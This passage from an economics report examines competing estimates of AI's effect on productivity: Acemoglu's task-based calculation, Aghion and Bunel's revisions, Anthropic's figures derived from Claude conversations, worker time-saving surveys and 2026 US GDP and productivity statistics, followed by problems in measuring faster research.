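The formula leaves out what the proofreaders do next because, in an efficient economy, an extra hour of work is worth about the same in every job, so moving a few people to other work doesn't change the saving. This reasoning assumes competitive markets, where prices reflect costs, and constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output. It also assumes a fixed list of tasks and a small improvement, because a task's share of costs changes once the task becomes much cheaper. The last two assumptions are the hardest to defend, since AI could easily create new tasks and make old ones several times faster.

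Hulten's formula gives the gain in TFP, but research budgets depend on output, which rises by more because more productive firms also invest in more equipment. The usual conversion divides the TFP gain by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 0.6, a TFP gain of 0.6 per cent eventually raises output per hour by 1 per cent.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known use of the formula for AI is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in April 2024. He started from an estimate that about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP, are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could significantly reduce the time they take. He assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy. From two studies of people using AI at work, he took an average labour saving of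 27 per cent. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14 per cent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

TFP therefore rises by 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71 per cent because Acemoglu then used a slightly higher labour share, 57 per cent. He thinks even these figures may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn and check, whereas many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success.

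In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same formula but choose inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. The table starts with the inputs from Acemoglu's draft and changes them one at a time to the values Aghion and Bunel prefer.

| Change to the inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70% | 0.07 |
| Exposed tasks: 60% instead of 19.9% | 2.12% | 0.21 |
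| Profitable share: 50% instead of 23% | 1.53% | 0.15 |
| Labour saving: 40% instead of 27% | 1.04% | 0.10 |
| All three changes | 6.84% | 0.68 |

Together, the changes multiply the estimate almost tenfold, though none looks dramatic alone. The exposed share makes the biggest difference, and Aghion and Bunel's figure for it, 60 per cent, is also their hardest choice to defend. Two studies that go through jobs task by task put the share at 18.5 and 19.9 per cent. The 60 per cent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. A job can require abilities that AI has, such as reading comprehension, even if AI cannot do most of its tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the study does not give a share of GDP, but they expect the exposed share of GDP to be similar.

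They have a stronger case on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. It is the share of this work that US firms would have found worthwhile to automate at the costs of the time. Using it for a decade implies that AI will get no cheaper. In the study's projections, the share reaches about 50 per cent after ten years if costs fall 22 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent if they halve every year. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall 13-fold a year, far faster than either. A firm must also pay to fit the system to its work, and that cost may fall more slowly.

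The estimates of labour savings differ because they are averages of different study results. Acemoglu averaged a 40 per cent gain among analysts and a 14 per cent gain among customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel replaced the 14 per cent with the 25 per cent that the staff reached later, and added a 55.8 per cent gain among programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because the programming task was so narrow. All three economists treat a rise in productivity as an equal fall in cost. But a worker who produces 25 per cent more per hour needs 20 per cent less time for the same work, so the true saving is somewhat smaller.

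Aghion and Bunel's full range is 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, from a negligible effect to one large enough to double recent US TFP growth.

Even a correct exposure figure would be a poor guide to how much people use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked nearly 14,000 US workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations they did, and which they used generative AI for. Exposure scores explained between 7 and 44 per cent of the variation in use across tasks, depending on the score. Clerical work had high exposure but relatively little use, possibly because of privacy rules or workers' limited technical skills. No more than 70 per cent of workers used AI for any one task. Acemoglu's calculation divides tasks into those that firms will move to AI and those they won't, but people doing almost identical work make different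 choices about using it.

### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* reached a much higher figure from a sample of 100,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. Claude estimated how long a professional would need for each task without AI and how long the user had taken with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 per cent. The paper weighted each task by its share of US wages, counted no saving on tasks that did not appear in the sample, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt current AI over ten years.

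The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, equivalent to about 1.1 points of TFP growth, or roughly 15 times Acemoglu's figure. Software developers accounted for 19 per cent of the gain. A personal blog, *AI Economics* (2026), attributes the entire gap between the two estimates to the gain per task. Going by Anthropic's figures, that appears to explain most of the gap, but not all of it. The researchers measured gains in logarithms, so an 80 per cent time saving became a gain of 1.61, six times Acemoglu's 0.27. For productivity to rise 18 per cent over ten years, gains of that size must cover about 11 per cent of the wage bill, more than twice the 4.6 per cent of the economy in Acemoglu's calculation.

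The 80 per cent figure is almost certainly too high for the economy as a whole. It excludes the time users spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. If a 90-minute job takes 18 minutes in the chat and 30 minutes to check, the saving is 47 per cent. People also tend to bring Claude the jobs they expect it to do well, but the calculation applies the saving on those jobs to every instance of the same task.

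Anthropic tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is decent evidence that Claude can judge how long work takes people without AI. The test did not cover the time saved, which also depends on what users do outside the conversation.

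Matching conversations to tasks introduces another error, because the software that classifies conversations usually has no data on the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data fell under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 per cent of workers have an occupation that lists this task. A lawyer editing a contract should count under legal drafting, which has a different wage and share of the economy.

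In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) published new data on how often Claude completes its tasks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company then reduced its growth estimate by about half. When businesses sent requests to Claude through their own software, it succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks that would take a person under an hour and about 45 per cent of those that would take over five hours. In ordinary conversations, where users can correct mistakes as they go, the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer.

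Failures can greatly reduce the time AI saves. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 minutes with AI, but the AI fails 40 per cent of the time and the worker then does the job by hand. The average time is 12 + 0.4 × 60, or 36 minutes. The saving drops from 80 per cent to 40 per cent, not counting the time it takes to notice the failure.

### What workers say they have saved

Bick, Blandin and Deming avoid the problem of combining tasks by surveying workers about their whole week. They ask generative AI users how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 5.4 per cent of their working time in November 2024. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 per cent of hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial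 Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), reached 2.17 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

These results break down into the same inputs as the forecasts. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, workers used AI in 6.3 per cent of their hours in that quarter and saved 2.2 per cent of their hours. Without AI, 100 hours of work would have taken about 102, and the tasks done with AI would have taken 8.5 of those hours instead of 6.3. AI was therefore helping with about 8 per cent of all work and cutting the time for that work by about 26 per cent. The table compares these figures with the forecasts. Its last row converts the rise in hours saved since late 2024 into TFP using Acemoglu's labour share, assuming that all the saved time became output.

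| Estimate | Share of work affected | Labour saved on that work | TFP points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 draft | 4.6% | 27% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Anthropic, before its revision | about 11% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Bick and colleagues, to mid-2026 | about 8% | 26% | 0.29 |

On this evidence, Acemoglu's figure of 27 per cent for labour saved looks about right, and Anthropic's 80 per cent looks far too high. But Acemoglu appears to have underestimated how much work AI would affect, since workers already use it for nearly twice the share of work he assumed for the whole decade.

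Survey respondents report their time in ranges, so the share of work done with AI is uncertain. In 2024 it was estimated at between 1.3 and 5.4 per cent of all work hours. Workers may also misjudge how much time they save, as some software developers have done in experiments.

If the reports are accurate and all the saved time became output, TFP would already be about 1.2 per cent higher by mid-2026, well above the gain Acemoglu predicted over a full decade. His forecast could still be roughly right if most of the saved time never becomes output.

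### From saved time to output

Workers who save time on a task may use that time to do more work or may simply work less. The St. Louis Fed points out that workers whose employers don't know they are using AI may take the saved time as leisure on the job, which makes them better off but doesn't raise measured productivity. Only 5.4 per cent of firms had formally adopted generative AI in early 2024, so much of the early use was probably informal.

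Even when people use the time they save to do more work, the extra work may not reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. A programmer who writes code three times as fast still needs colleagues to review it, and customers may not want three times as many programs. Downloads are also an imperfect measure, because a better version of an existing program can be valuable without attracting new users. Still, a growth estimate based on coding activity would be up to about six times as high as one based on releases.

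The same shrinkage would reconcile two surveys that seem to conflict. In late 2025, US workers were saving about 2 per cent of all hours, while the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported an average productivity gain of 0.29 per cent over three years. One sixth of 2 per cent is 0.33 per cent, close to the executives' figure. The match may be a coincidence, since software is not typical of other work and the executives were in four countries, but it shows that both groups could be answering accurately.

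AI has shown little effect on profits or pay so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. In the Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but their pay hardly changed.

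Neither result proves that output failed to rise. If competing firms all cut their costs, they may have to pass the saving on in lower prices, and national output can grow while profits stay flat. Employers may also keep gains that never appear in wages. But a large productivity gain should eventually raise profits, pay or the quantity customers buy, and these studies show little sign of such increases yet.

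### Weak links

Time saved on tasks doesn't fully translate into more output, partly because tasks depend on one another. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster with AI but still has to travel to each house. Suppose an inspection takes four hours of writing and four hours of travelling and looking around, and the inspector works 40 hours a week.

| | Writing | Visiting | Total | Inspections a week |
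|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 5 |
| Writing 2 times as fast | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 6.7 |
| Writing 10 times as fast | 0.4 hours | 4 hours | 4.4 hours | 9.1 |
| Writing takes no time | 0 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 10 |

The first doubling of the inspector's writing speed raises her output by a third. Once she writes at ten times her original speed, another doubling raises output by less than 5 per cent, because writing now takes 9 per cent of her time, down from half. However fast she writes, she cannot do more than ten inspections a week. Economists call the visit a weak link, because it limits the output of the whole process.

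The inspector can spend the saved time on visits. Suppose instead that a company employs 50 writers and 50 visitors, and that nobody can do both jobs. If AI makes the writers ten times as productive, the company still cannot inspect more houses than before. Retraining 41 of the writers as visitors would raise the number of inspections by about 80 per cent. Gains therefore depend on how easily people can move to the slower tasks, and moving them can take years.

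Hulten's formula works poorly here because the improvement is so large. Writing starts as half of all costs, and a tenfold speed-up is a gain of 2.3 in natural logarithms. Multiplying the two implies about 16 inspections a week, more than the inspector could do even if writing took no time. The formula effectively assumes that she keeps spending half her week on writing and that clients value the extra reports.

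The problem hardly affects Acemoglu's estimate, since a 27 per cent saving on 4.6 per cent of the economy is small enough for the formula to work, but it matters a great deal for Anthropic's. If 11 per cent of work becomes five times as fast and every other task still has to be done in the same proportion, output per hour rises by about 10 per cent over ten years, around half of the original estimate even before allowing for failed tasks. The true reduction is probably smaller, because firms can often substitute one task for another. An insurer, for example, might accept an AI analysis of photographs in place of some visits. The same constraint appears in models of runaway growth, where the tasks that AI cannot do may hold back everything else.

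### What lies outside the formula

Critics of the low estimates object mainly to what the calculation leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones from the start. New tasks, better models, reorganised firms and faster innovation could all add to growth, but a sum of time saved on existing work doesn't include them.

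New tasks are hard to value because nobody was doing them before. A small shop might use AI to analyse every customer complaint, which it would never have paid a person to do. An estimate that counts only savings on existing tasks values this work at zero. Using the full professional fee instead would overstate the gain, since the shop had already decided the work was not worth that much, so the true value lies somewhere between zero and the fee.

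Jones and Tonetti explain why later improvements in machines can matter more than the initial switch to automation. When automation happens gradually, a firm switches a task from people to machines at the point where the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve much faster than people do. If a task costs $100 with either a person or a machine when the firm switches, and the machine then gets 20 per cent cheaper every year, the cost falls to $33 after five years. A forecaster who measures the saving soon after adoption and applies it to a whole decade will miss most of the gain.

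*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tries to account for improvement in AI models. In its experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of model progress was associated with an 8 per cent reduction in task time. The paper projects an average productivity gain of 175.1 per cent, then multiplies it by the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9 per cent) and the labour share (57 per cent). This gives a productivity gain of about 20 per cent over ten years, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

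That figure comes from treating a productivity gain as a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175 per cent more productive needs 64 per cent less time for the same work, and no saving can exceed 100 per cent. Using 64 per cent gives a gain of about 7 per cent over ten years, close to Aghion and Bunel's central estimate. The calculation also assumes that firms will find AI profitable for every exposed task. If it is profitable for only 23 per cent of them, as Acemoglu assumes, the gain falls below 2 per cent. Better models make a large difference, but a much smaller one than the paper's headline result implies.

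In the past, the largest gains from new technology have come from reorganising work around it. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a central rotating shaft. The large gains came only in the 1910s, when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the factory around an assembly line. Measuring the time saved in the old layout would not have predicted those gains.

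Aghion and Bunel therefore make a second estimate from history. If AI matches the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and if it matches that of information technology in the United States around 2000, it will add 0.8 points. This estimate includes gains from reorganisation and new tasks, but it assumes that AI will raise growth as much as two of the most successful technologies in history. In both cases, the faster growth ended once most of the economy had adopted the technology. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 per cent before electrification to 3.1 per cent during it, then fell to 1.4 per cent.

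Aghion and Bunel leave faster innovation out of both estimates, though it could make the gain last longer. They say their task-based figure may therefore be a lower bound, but they also warn that weak competition among AI suppliers could reduce the gain. Leaving innovation out at this stage helps forecasters of AI timelines avoid counting AI's direct help with research twice.

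## Reading AI's effect in the growth statistics

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's first estimate, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in non-farm businesses grew by 3.6 per cent. It grew by an average of 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If AI caused the whole difference, most of the task-based estimates were far too low. But data-centre construction can raise GDP, and strong demand can raise output per hour, without AI making anybody better at their work.

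In late November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised GDP growth by 0.9 points, to 4.3 per cent. The BLS had calculated its figure of 3.6 per cent for growth in output per hour before that revision. If growth in business output is revised up by the same amount and the figure for hours doesn't change, growth in output per hour would be about 4.5 per cent.

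Some of the extra growth came from revised price data. According to Prokerala's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because BEA had revised its software price figures. Statisticians calculate real investment by dividing spending by a price index. If companies spend 10 per cent more on software, real investment rises about 8 per cent if the index shows prices rising 2 per cent, and about 12 per cent if it shows them falling 2 per cent, even though the companies own the same programs in both cases. AI is likely to make such revisions more common, because it is hard to estimate what this year's software would have cost last year if nothing like it existed then.

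### What a data centre adds to GDP

BEA calculates GDP by adding consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. Data centres, servers and software count as investment. An AI company's spending to train a model on rented computers also counts if the company records it as research and development.

The GDP formula subtracts imports because its other items include foreign goods, while GDP covers only domestic production. Suppose a US company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on servers from Mexico. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. The Mexican servers neither raise nor lower US GDP.

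Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, applied this accounting to the first three quarters of 2025. They subtracted imports of technology products from investment in computers, related equipment and software, which makes up about 4 per cent of GDP. The national accounts do not separate AI from other computing, so the results cover office laptops as well as AI chips.

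| Annual rates | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in tech investment | 36% | 20% | 5% |
| Tech contribution to GDP growth, net of imports (points) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer contribution (points) | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GDP growth | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |

In the first quarter, tech investment contributed more than 1 point before the subtraction and about 0.3 points after it. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the net contribution was around 20 per cent of GDP growth over the nine months, though the quarterly figures in the table imply closer to 15 per cent.

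Other economists reached much higher figures by not subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues cite Jason Furman of Harvard, who attributed 92 per cent of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software. Furman's figure measures what Americans bought, but much of the work of making it was done in Asia and Mexico. Before subtracting imports, the research firm Evercore ISI calculated that the AI investment boom contributed 70 per cent of growth in the same half-year. After subtracting them, its results were similar to those of Carpinelli and colleagues.

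Subtracting imports can also go too far, because many imported servers contain chips that Nvidia designed in California. If the income from that design work isn't recorded as an export of services, the accounts understate the American share of the server's value. Investment figures also leave out what technology firms produce with equipment they already own. Carpinelli and colleagues captured some of this output in a second calculation, which used the value added by computer manufacturers, data-processing firms and computer services firms. These industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or roughly 40 per cent of all growth in the half-year. That probably overstates AI's contribution, since much of these industries' work is unrelated to AI.

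Similar arithmetic gives a rough figure for the third quarter of 2026. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent and investment in software at 9.6 per cent. If each made up 2 per cent of GDP, they contributed about 0.9 points before imports. If half of the extra equipment came from abroad, the net contribution was about 0.6 points, or a sixth of the 3.4 per cent first reported. On this arithmetic, most of the growth came from elsewhere, though some economists in Business Standard's *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* have a point when they say that AI spending makes the strong GDP figure a poor picture of the economy.

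GDP also doesn't subtract the value that equipment loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. If a country has $100 billion of chips that last four years, it must spend $25 billion a year to keep the same capacity, and GDP counts the domestic part of that spending as output. For this reason, Carpinelli and colleagues expect the data-centre boom to raise net income much less than gross income in the long run.

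Once a data centre opens, its sales can also add to GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. A rack in constant use would pay for itself in about a year, so sales of computing could soon add as much to GDP as construction did. But these rents are published prices, and big customers negotiate their own contracts, so the true payback time may be longer.

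How these sales enter GDP depends on the buyer. A consumer's chatbot subscription counts directly. A car maker's subscription is an input, like steel, and adds to GDP only if the car maker then produces more, or the same cars with less of another input. A productivity gain from using AI would appear in the car maker's output, whereas the data-centre figures above mostly measure the business of supplying AI.

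### More machines or better methods

Growth accounting, the method behind TFP estimates, divides growth in output per hour into three parts:

growth in output per hour = (capital share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour share × growth in workforce quality) + TFP growth

Workforce quality covers experience and education, and pay is used to estimate how much each kind of worker produces. If firms stop hiring beginners, the average employee becomes more experienced and output per hour rises, even though no individual worker has become more productive.

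In the illustrative table below, capital receives 40 per cent of income and labour 60 per cent. Workforce quality grows by a third of a per cent a year throughout.

| | Ordinary year | Building boom | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in capital per hour | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Contribution of capital | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Contribution of workforce quality | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| TFP growth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
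| Growth in output per hour | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The building boom and the better methods raise output per hour by the same amount. The boom lasts only as long as companies keep adding equipment faster than before. Better methods stay in use after the spending stops, but growth stays higher only while firms keep finding new ones.

AI equipment makes the split of growth between capital and TFP sensitive to assumptions about how long assets last. Statisticians weight each kind of capital by what it would cost to rent for a year. With a 5 per cent return and even depreciation, a $10 million building that lasts 40 years would rent for about $0.75 million, and $10 million of chips that last four years for about $3 million. A dollar of chips counts for four times as much as a dollar of building. If the chips actually last eight years, their rent falls to $1.75 million, and an economist who assumed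 four years would credit too much growth to capital and too little to TFP.

Estimates of TFP growth also depend on the income shares. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output in the BLS data fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Using 53 per cent for labour and 47 per cent for capital in the building-boom column raises capital's contribution from 1.6 to 1.9 points and lowers TFP growth from 1.0 to about 0.7. Keeping the old shares would attribute some of the effect of new machines to better methods.

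The quarterly BLS release does not separate the three causes, so the 3.6 per cent could contain any mixture of them. Output rose at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent while hours rose at only 0.1 per cent, so little of the growth came from additional hours of work. It could still have come from more equipment or busier staff.

### Why one strong quarter says little

Expressing quarterly growth as an annual rate magnifies small errors. Growth of 3.6 per cent a year is about 0.9 per cent a quarter. If statisticians overestimate output by 0.25 per cent in one quarter only, the annual growth rate for that quarter will be about one percentage point too high, and the next quarter's will be about one point too low.

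The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the fastest in two years, but was only 1.9 per cent higher than a year earlier. A year later, the quarterly growth rate was 3.6 per cent, annualised, and the rise over twelve months was 2.1 per cent. Productivity growth therefore slowed sharply by the quarterly measure but barely changed by the twelve-month one.

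GDP has been just as erratic. Growth was 4.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5 per cent in the fourth, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). A 43-day federal government shutdown fell entirely within the fourth quarter. Quarterly swings this large do not reflect comparable changes in AI's usefulness.

Changes in demand can alter output per hour even when technology stays the same. A restaurant with ten staff might serve 200 meals on a quiet evening and 230 on a busy one, a 15 per cent rise in productivity that lasts only as long as the extra demand. Economists call this a change in utilisation. In the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending grew at a rate of 4.2 per cent and business spending on equipment at 21.8 per cent, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation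 remains high in October* (2026). Firms facing that much demand are likely to work their existing staff harder before they hire. John Fernald, an economist who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, developed a quarterly TFP series that tries to remove this effect, partly by using changes in the length of the working week to estimate how hard firms are working.

Errors in measuring hours worked can also distort productivity growth. If hours in the third quarter really grew at 1.1 per cent instead of 0.1, growth in output per hour would drop from 3.6 to about 2.6 per cent. A shortage of workers can also push up productivity, because employers who cannot hire may get more output from their existing staff. The Business Times reports that the United States added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, against 2.0 million in 2024, and that economists blamed trade and immigration policy for reducing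 both the demand for workers and the supply.

Revisions to productivity growth figures are large compared with any plausible effect of AI. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September, put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 per cent. By November the BLS had raised the figure to 2.1 per cent. That 0.7-point change is about ten times the yearly gain in total factor productivity that Acemoglu expects from AI.

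Longer averages are steadier, but they depend on the start date. The Tribune reports that output per hour has grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. Over almost seven years, the extra 0.7 percentage points a year have made output per hour about 5 per cent higher than it would have been at the old rate.

The Productivity Institute, a British research body, calculated average growth in output per hour from two starting points, using data up to the third quarter of 2025. Growth averaged 2.0 per cent a year from the end of 2019 but only 1.3 per cent a year from the first quarter of 2021. These figures imply that almost half of the gain came in the first 15 months, well before ChatGPT was released. In 2020 the pandemic closed restaurants, hotels and shops, where output per hour is low, so the average for the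 remaining jobs was higher, and growth measured from 2019 includes that increase.

The average has since risen from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. Adding one more year of growth at 2.1 per cent could not have raised it that much, so most of the increase must come from revisions to earlier years. The higher average therefore does not show that AI sped up productivity growth in 2026.

### The dispute over what the data show

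Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the research agenda on transformative AI, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity was now visible. He estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and stressed that output had stayed strong while hiring was weak. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* also describes generally firm productivity growth since late 2022, but cautions against reading much into single quarters.

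Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in the same month that AI was everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data. He saw no sign of it in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation. Carpinelli and colleagues similarly argue that AI has so far appeared in the national accounts as spending, and that productivity gains will take longer because firms must first redesign how they work.

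The timing is a problem for Brynjolfsson's case. Haver's run of strong growth begins at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, but few firms had formally adopted generative AI even by early 2024, so AI can hardly explain the first year of that growth. Brynjolfsson also wrote before BEA reported very weak growth for the fourth quarter of 2025. The shutdown makes that quarter poor evidence against him, but the weak result shows how much a yearly estimate can depend on a quarter that hasn't been measured yet.

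Comparing industries should help to identify AI's effect, because the gain from using AI ought to be largest where people use it most. Manufacturing uses AI less than professional services do, and its output per hour rose at a rate of only 0.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. But the Productivity Institute's figures show that manufacturing had also averaged 0.3 per cent a year since 2019. The gap between the industries therefore fits the AI explanation but isn't evidence for it, because it existed before the technology. The fast growth of computer services firms in 2025 is no better as evidence, since many of them sell AI or build the systems that run it.

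Surveys of workers and executives give a rough range for AI's contribution to productivity growth. If all the extra time that workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues reported saving since late 2024 became output, it would add about 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported gains of only about 0.1 points a year. Output per hour grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, 0.6 points above the 2007–2019 average, so AI could account for most of the difference or very little of it.

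More data will settle this only slowly. Suppose growth in output per hour typically varies by 1 percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The average over n years then has a standard error, which measures its uncertainty, of 1/√n points. A steady AI effect of 1 point would take four years of data to reach two standard errors, an effect of 0.5 points would take 16 years, and an effect of 0.1 points would take 400. AI's contribution may grow quickly, which would shorten the wait. For now, the aggregate figures can rule out only a very large effect, so one strong quarter should change a forecaster's timeline very little.

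### Gains that the statistics may miss

GDP counts what people pay, so it can miss much of the value of a cheap or free service. Suppose a woman pays an adviser $200 a year to fill in her tax return and then starts using a free chatbot. If the result is just as good, she is $200 better off, but spending on tax advice falls by $200. Economists use the term "consumer surplus" for the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

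Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis estimated in 2025 that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. They asked people how much money they would want to give up the tools for a month, then multiplied by the number of users. The total is about 0.3 per cent of US GDP, so including it would not have transformed the growth figures. The estimate could also be far off, because people struggle to price something they have never had to buy. Consumer surplus is evidence that AI is useful, but it doesn't pay for more AI research, because it consists of money that users keep or benefits that aren't money.

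New products pose a deeper problem for growth statistics, as the economist Phil Trammell explains in an interview with Epoch AI. He imagines an economy on the Mongol steppe where horses are the only good. An ordinary measure of real consumption doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, so with enough horses it can exceed any level. Yet no number of horses would give a rider what a middle-class American has today. Trammell concludes that a single number cannot capture growth from new kinds of goods. If AI mostly produces more of what already exists, real GDP might grow extremely fast while people's lives improve far less. Lives could also change a great deal with unremarkable GDP growth, if AI mostly produces new things. Defining transformative AI as 30 per cent growth would include the first case and could miss the second.

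Firms also make investments that the accounts leave out. A company that spends months redesigning its work around AI is building something of lasting value, but statisticians usually see only that it paid wages and produced less. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. Measured productivity first falls below the true figure, then rises above it when the investment starts to raise output.

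A hypothetical firm has 100 hours of work a week and normally produces 100 units. In the second year it spends 5 of those hours on reorganisation, and in the third it returns to full production with better methods.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 95 | 103 |
| Unmeasured investment | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Measured growth in output per hour | – | −5% | 8.4% |
| Growth including the investment | – | 0% | 3% |

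A forecaster who looked only at year 2 would think AI had made the firm less productive, and one who looked only at year 3 would expect far too much from it. This measurement error was large for earlier computing. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 per cent above the official figure if the statistics had included the unmeasured investment that accompanied computer hardware and software.

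The J-curve is a weaker defence of AI than it may seem. The accounts understate growth only while unmeasured investment is rising as a share of output. If it rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent of output in a year, measured growth that year is 0.5 percentage points too low, but if it then stays at 1 per cent, the part of the error that comes from missing output disappears from the growth rate. A company that reorganises badly also shows a fall in productivity at first, so it can't be distinguished from one whose investment will pay off until the gains arrive or fail to.

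A new technology can take decades to raise measured productivity growth. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s, after firms had been buying computers for decades. Paul David compared computers with electricity in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In 1899, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in US factories. They took about another twenty years to reach half, and factory productivity surged in the 1920s.

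Part of that delay arose because factory owners had little reason to replace buildings and steam engines that still worked. An office can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but retraining people, rewriting contracts and changing who is responsible for mistakes may take nearly as long as they did a century ago. A delay of several years would be unsurprising even if AI turns out to be as important as electricity. However, economists chose computers and electric motors as examples because the gains eventually came.

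## Measuring whether research has become faster

AI could speed up research long before it visibly affects national productivity, because a laboratory can start using it without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise. Detecting a speedup requires measuring both the progress researchers make in a year and the effort they put in. Both are hard to observe, so most studies measure something easier, such as papers, code or the hours people say they have saved.

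Counts of published papers can rise even if research isn't progressing any faster. A biologist who splits one study into three papers has published three times as much without learning anything more. Paper counts can also miss progress, since an experiment that saves other laboratories years of wasted work still counts as one paper.

### Research productivity before AI

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual baseline. It divides the yearly growth rate of a technology by the number of "effective researchers", which is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A company that spends $1 billion a year when such a worker earns $100,000 has 10,000 effective researchers, even if half of the money goes on equipment.

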